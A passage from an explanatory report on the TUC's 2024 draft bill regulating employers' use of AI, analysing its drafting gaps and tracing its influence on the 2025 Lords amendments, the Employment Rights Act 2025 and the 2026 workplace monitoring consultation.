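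The UK government accepts much of this. Its paper says that early consultation can reveal inaccurate data or false assumptions about how people work, and can prevent later disputes. It also cites research by the polling company Gallup, in which business units in the top half for employee engagement were more than twice as likely to succeed as those in the bottom half. But Gallup measured engagement in general, not consultation on technology, and successful businesses may find it easier to keep their staff engaged.

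The argument that the bill would give employers certainty is stronger in principle than it is for this draft. According to the same paper, employers do not always understand the existing rules, so a clear list of steps could help them. The 40-person firm would at least know that it needed a WAIRA, a register and a trained reviewer, but not whom to consult, whether its settings counted as modifying the software, or what would count as a sufficient audit.

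### Reliance on tribunals

The bill can also look too weak. Section 14 prohibits high-risk decision-making without a WAIRA, but an employer that ignored this would face no penalty unless somebody brought a claim. A rejected applicant would have to discover that the firm had used AI, and would normally have six months from the breach to complain. The tribunal could allow longer, taking into account how visible the breach was. Even if the claim succeeded, an applicant who would not have got the job anyway might receive little compensation.

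The UK government says that a statutory code of practice, an alternative to the bill, would depend on workers bringing tribunal claims, and that some concerns would never reach a tribunal. The TUC bill would be stronger than a code because it would create new rights and make the employer prove compliance. It would still depend on individuals to bring claims, except where a union could complain about a failure to consult it or supply data.

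Regulators could not fill much of this gap. Schedule 4 makes it a criminal offence to refuse, without a reasonable excuse, a regulator's demand for a WAIRA or register. But the demand covers only information the employer has, so a firm that never wrote a WAIRA would have none to hand over. The paperwork would fall mainly on firms that tried to comply, while a careless employer might risk not doing it.

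### Was the bill "ready-to-go"?

The draft was not ready for employers to follow on the first day, although the TUC called it "ready-to-go". That description fits only the draft's structure, which has definitions, duties, exceptions and remedies in the form that Parliament uses.

The "£xx" caps are the most visible gap, but the bill also sets two different limits on awards against an employer that breaches sections 14 to 18 and then ignores a tribunal's recommendation. Section 44 leaves the maximum award blank, while section 20 sets it at the upper limit for data protection fines, which is £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Which limit applies could determine whether a 40-person firm would survive the maximum award.

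Other drafting errors are easier to fix. An employer need not offer human reconsideration where it is not reasonably practicable to provide "an explanation", wording that Allen and Masters seem to have copied from the previous section. Read literally, this would let an employer refuse a human review because the software was hard to explain, which is when an applicant most needs one. Section 39 would also insert three different provisions into the 1992 Act, all numbered 198D.

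The matters left to ministers are more serious. Ministers would decide the form of a WAIRA, how employers should consult, what training a reviewer needs, and which standards and certificates count towards the audit defence. They could also define what is reasonably practicable for the register, explanations and reconsideration, and so how much work those duties involve. Most of these rules would be made under the negative procedure, taking effect unless either House of Parliament objects.

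Delegating technical detail to ministers is normal, and they would have had two years to write it before the Act took full effect. But the bill required the Equality and Human Rights Commission to publish its guidance on discrimination only "every two years from commencement" of the relevant section. Unless ministers brought that section into force early, the first edition could have arrived two years after employers began to need it for the audit defence.

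## Did Parliament or the government take up its ideas?

None of the TUC bill had become law by December 2026. The clearest sign of its influence in Parliament came in July 2025, when a Liberal Democrat peer cited it in support of an amendment that he then withdrew. The government was considering a duty to consult staff that resembled part of the bill, but it attributed the idea to a separate Labour pledge.

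### Labour's pledge on surveillance

Labour's Plan to Make Work Pay promised that, "at a minimum", employers would have to consult and negotiate before introducing surveillance technology. They would have to do so "with a view to agreement" with unions, or with elected staff representatives where there was no union. This would not override any collective agreement on surveillance, according to the passage the TUC quotes in its response to the 2026 consultation.

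Labour published the plan in May 2024, about a month after the TUC bill, so the bill could have influenced it. But the plan developed from an older Labour programme, the New Deal for Working People, and the pledge may have had other sources. The Communication Workers Union's Eastern No5 Branch says the union raised workplace surveillance before the 2024 election at Labour's National Policy Forum, which helps to write the party's programme.

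Section 39 of the TUC bill requires consultation "with a view to reaching agreement", which is very close to Labour's phrase. The similarity does not show that either copied the other, because both follow the law on collective redundancies. They also differ in scope, since Labour's pledge applies to surveillance technology whether or not it uses AI, while the TUC bill applies to decisions that AI makes or supports, including decisions about job applicants who are not being monitored.

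### The new government's plans for AI law

Labour won the election on 4 July 2024. On 26 July, the technology department described its plans for AI legislation in a written statement, which the UK Parliament published as *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2024). The law would apply to the few companies developing the most powerful models and would put the AI Safety Institute, the government's testing body, on a statutory footing. It would "avoid creating new rules for those using AI".

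Employers that buy software to rank applicants or set shifts are users of AI, so the planned law would not have covered them, though the TUC bill would regulate them. But the department was describing only its AI legislation. Ministers could still regulate employers through employment law, and the Plan to Make Work Pay committed them to some regulation of this kind. That autumn, *Next Steps to Make Work Pay* repeated the government's promise to consult on surveillance technology.

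The Employment Rights Bill, the government's main package of employment reforms, did not include the right to switch off, which some lawyers had seen as one of the TUC bill's best links to Labour policy. Justin Madders had been sympathetic to the TUC bill in opposition and became employment rights minister after the election, but the government did not introduce the bill.

### The amendments of June 2025

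On 5 June 2025, Lord Clement-Jones moved three linked amendments on AI at work to the Employment Rights Bill in a House of Lords committee. Amendment 148 defined an AI system. Amendment 149 required the assessment known as a WAIRIA before an employer implemented or developed a system that might significantly affect employment rights and conditions. Amendment 150 required employers to consult staff or unions at least a month before deployment.

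These duties closely resemble those in the TUC bill, and the names WAIRA and WAIRIA are nearly the same. But in the speech recorded in Hansard, Clement-Jones credited the Institute for the Future of Work and an all-party parliamentary group on the same subject, and said that "we" had coined the term WAIRIA.

The institute had a seat on the TUC bill's advisory committee, so it could have taken ideas from the TUC's project into the amendments or contributed its own ideas to both. The similarities therefore show that the amendments and the bill came from the same circle of reformers, but not that one was drafted from the other.

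Baroness O'Grady also connected the debate to the TUC, which she led when it published its AI manifesto in 2021. According to Parallel Parliament, she recalled two of the manifesto's demands: a right to human review of hiring and firing decisions, and for employers to agree with workers how to introduce new technology. She asked the minister whether the government would deal with these new challenges as well as older problems like insecure work in the gig economy. She did not connect the debate to the TUC's 2024 draft bill, so her speech is good evidence of the TUC's longer campaign but not of the draft's effect.

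Lord Sharpe opposed the amendments for the Conservatives, mainly because of the burden on employers. The minister promised to work with unions, employers and experts, and to promote best practice against intrusive surveillance and discriminatory algorithms. The minister also promised to consult on the proposals in the Plan to Make Work Pay "in due course". Clement-Jones called the reply probably the most comprehensive statement on AI regulation he had heard in that Parliament. He also complained that the government did not want a general AI law but kept telling peers that each bill was the wrong place to legislate about AI.

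### Clement-Jones names the TUC bill

He returned to the subject in July, at the bill's report stage, with a single amendment, 111ZA. This time he named the TUC bill. According to Hansard, he told peers that it proposed AI risk assessments, consultation before employers introduced AI, and a right to human review of high-risk decisions. He also cited the Institute for the Future of Work's proposal for an Accountability for Algorithms Act, which would require impact assessments in advance. He said the TUC and the institute had worked on the problem for four years, and asked whether it was too much to expect the government to take a clear position on their proposals.

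Clement-Jones cited the TUC's bill when arguing for amendment 111ZA, but he had already proposed the main idea by then, since he described 111ZA as a retabled version of his June amendment. There is no direct evidence that he or anyone else used the bill to write the amendment's text.

111ZA was much narrower than the TUC bill. It would require employers to carry out a WAIRIA where AI might significantly affect matters such as recruitment, access to work, pay, contractual terms or health. They would have to record the system's purpose, set up monitoring, and explain the measures and methods behind the assessment. They would also have to review the assessment at least every 12 months, after substantial changes to the system, and when there was evidence of unforeseen risks. The TUC bill does not require a review in either of the last two cases.

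The July amendment omitted the duty to consult, although Clement-Jones still argued for consultation in his speech. The amendment also gave individuals no right to an explanation or to human review, and it did not change the burden of proof in discrimination claims. Enforcement would have depended largely on guidance from the Fair Work Agency, the new enforcement body for employment rights. Compared with the TUC bill, 111ZA would have exposed employers to far less risk and helped rejected applicants much less.

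### Lord Holmes's alternative

Lord Holmes supported 111ZA and spoke to nine amendments of his own, numbered 168 to 176. Some address the same problems as the TUC bill, but Holmes gave other sources for the main ones. He took many of the principles in amendment 168 from the Conservative government's 2023 white paper, which the TUC had criticised for having no statutory force. Amendment 169, which would have required organisations to appoint an AI responsible officer, came largely from his own Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill.

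Holmes had introduced that bill in November 2023, five months before the TUC published its draft. Unlike the TUC bill, it covers AI throughout the economy and would create a central AI authority. It fell with the 2024 election, and Holmes reintroduced it in March 2025, but it has not become law.

Holmes's amendment on recruitment, number 174, comes closest to the TUC's concerns. It proposed only a review, but he used it to describe an applicant who misses a shortlist without knowing that AI was involved. He said that even an applicant who found out would have no regulator to complain to, because none is responsible for recruitment. The TUC bill would address this through the employer's register, the right to an explanation and a tribunal claim.

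Holmes also repeated a complaint Clement-Jones had made in June. The government said it preferred to regulate AI sector by sector, but when peers proposed AI rules for bills on product safety, data and then employment, ministers told them, "This is not the legislation for AI". Holmes asked how ministers would regulate AI if they wanted neither a general law nor sector-specific clauses.

### The minister's reply and the Act

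Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, responding for the government, said existing regulators were best placed to oversee AI "at the point of use" because they understood their own sectors. This answer did not address Holmes's point that recruitment has no such regulator. On amendment 174, she referred to guidance on AI in recruitment that the previous government had published in 2024. The government was also developing AI management essentials, a voluntary tool for businesses, especially small ones.

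She gave a stronger reason for rejecting amendment 171, which would have required workers' informed consent before an employer used their data in AI. She said that employers have so much power over staff that consent is often not a suitable basis for using their data, and that the law therefore allows other grounds. This objection would not have applied to the TUC bill, because it relies on assessment, consultation and review instead of individual consent.

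Jones also said the consultation that ministers had promised would look at the effects of AI on jobs and skills, best practice against intrusive surveillance and discriminatory algorithms, and how best to make surveillance technology subject to consultation and negotiation. She did not mention the TUC bill. Clement-Jones objected that she "could not even acknowledge" the TUC's work, which he called ground-breaking. He said he had expected a fuller answer, and withdrew the amendment without a vote.

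The resulting Employment Rights Act 2025 has no equivalent of the WAIRA or of the TUC's duty to consult on AI. *Workplace surveillance technologies*, by the law firm Osborne Clarke, lists the government's surveillance proposal as "Not part of the ERA". The Act strengthened collective bargaining more generally, but apparently did not extend statutory bargaining to new technologies and AI, since the TUC told the Commons Business and Trade Committee in July 2026 that the government should "now" do so.

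That submission, the TUC's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), also asks the government to legislate for the TUC bill's provisions, including impact assessments, human oversight of high-risk decisions and stronger data rights for workers. More than two years after the bill's launch, the TUC was still campaigning for it and did not treat any later measure as a substitute.

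### The 2026 consultation

The promised consultation opened on 8 July 2026, 13 months after the June debate, and closed on 30 September. It was about workplace monitoring technologies, the government's new name for what Labour had called surveillance technologies. The UK government offered three options and said it had no settled preference among them:

- Option A was a statutory code of practice with supporting guidance. Breaking the code would not give a worker grounds for a claim. But if a worker won another claim to which the code was relevant, such as unfair dismissal, a tribunal could adjust the compensation by up to 25%.
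- Option B was a legal duty to consult and negotiate with unions or elected representatives before introducing or significantly changing monitoring technology. Tribunals would enforce it, possibly through protective awards, which are payments to workers whom the employer failed to consult.
- Option C was guidance alone, with no new obligations.

Only Option B would create a duty like those in the TUC bill. The table compares it with the bill and the July 2025 amendment.

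| | TUC bill | Amendment 111ZA | Option B |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Mainly AI decisions that could significantly affect staff or jobseekers | AI that may significantly affect employment rights and conditions | New or significantly changed monitoring technology, with or without AI |
| New risk assessment | Yes | Yes | No |
| Duty to consult | Yes | No | Yes |
| Individual right to explanation and human review | Yes | No | No |
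| Main enforcement | Employment tribunals | Fair Work Agency guidance | Employment tribunals |

Option B corresponds mainly to section 39 of the TUC bill. An employer would have to seek agreement but, as under the bill, could go ahead without it. The government said the duty would most easily apply to employees, and asked whether it should extend to other workers. The answer matters most for taxi drivers and couriers who get work through apps. Monitoring often affects them heavily, but they are typically not employees and find it harder to organise representation. Section 15 of the TUC bill would give workers as well as employees a right to direct consultation.

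Some of the answers the government invited would go further than the TUC. Respondents could say that an employer should need agreement to proceed in specified high-risk cases, which would amount to a union veto. They could also choose a remedy that suspended the technology until the employer had consulted properly. However, these were only answer options in a questionnaire, and the government's own description of Option B leaves the final decision with the employer.

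The paper also lists eight principles of good practice, several of which overlap with the TUC bill. Under these principles, employers should explain how monitoring data may influence decisions, check whether performance scores disadvantage groups such as disabled or part-time staff, and give workers a clear way to challenge a result. Similar principles are common in data protection and equality law, and the government says it based these on existing requirements. They would not become new duties under Options A and C.

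The paper does not cite the TUC bill. It credits the Plan to Make Work Pay with the idea of a duty to consult. The bill may still have helped keep the subject on the agenda, but no government publication shows that officials worked from its text.

### From a pledge to an open question

The consultation was also weaker than Labour's pledge of consultation and negotiation "at a minimum". In July 2025 Jones was still talking about how best to require them, but a year later the government asked whether it should intervene at all. It said that "no intervention remains a legitimate outcome" if the evidence did not show a clear problem. Options A and C would both fall short of the pledge.

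The TUC replied on 28 September. It welcomed the consultation but began by quoting the pledge in full, including the words "at a minimum", which ministers had left out of their foreword. The Communication Workers Union strongly supported Option B and wanted employers to consult before finalising a purchase. It also called for mandatory impact assessments, discrimination testing and human oversight of significant decisions. The TUC bill includes all three measures but Option B includes none of them, so even if the government had adopted Option B, it would have delivered only part of what the bill proposed.

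The union warned that ministers might not choose Option B because of "likely business opposition". The British Retail Consortium, which represents retailers, says in its *Workplace Monitoring Technologies Consultation* that it had been discussing the proposals with the government since summer 2025. It calls the legal duty the most burdensome option.

### The position in December 2026

The government does not appear to have published its response by early December. On 3 December, *UK considers future of using workplace monitoring tools* (Hodge, 2026) still described the matter as under consideration.

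Pressure for a general AI law had grown in the meantime. On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers from several parties, called for an AI bill and a single regulator. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), mentions evidence that AI had flagged workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. The committee's summary of the findings, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), recommends stricter duties for riskier systems and an obligation to tell people when AI significantly affects them. The committee also argues that having a "human in the loop" does not by itself make human involvement meaningful.

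The TUC would agree with much of this, but the committee's main criticism is that the law puts too much responsibility on organisations that use AI and too little on the companies that design it. The TUC bill puts most of its duties on employers, who are users. A law that followed the committee's approach could therefore help workers without containing much of the TUC's text.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also concentrated on developers. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, is mainly about the most advanced AI models. The gaps it identifies include independent checks of companies' safety claims, incident reporting and a power to stop dangerous systems.

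Prime Minister Andy Burnham took up that debate on 30 November before the Liaison Committee, in which the chairs of Commons committees question the prime minister. He called on nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026) shows that he was answering a question about companies that use AI to improve AI. His call was therefore on a different subject from the TUC's demand for human review, though the two sound alike.

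Burnham's government wants an international agreement on AI safeguards before it introduces a dedicated British law, and plans to seek that agreement through its 2027 G20 presidency, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That makes an early AI bill unlikely. Ministers could put a duty to consult on monitoring in an employment bill without waiting for the agreement, but they had not said whether they would.
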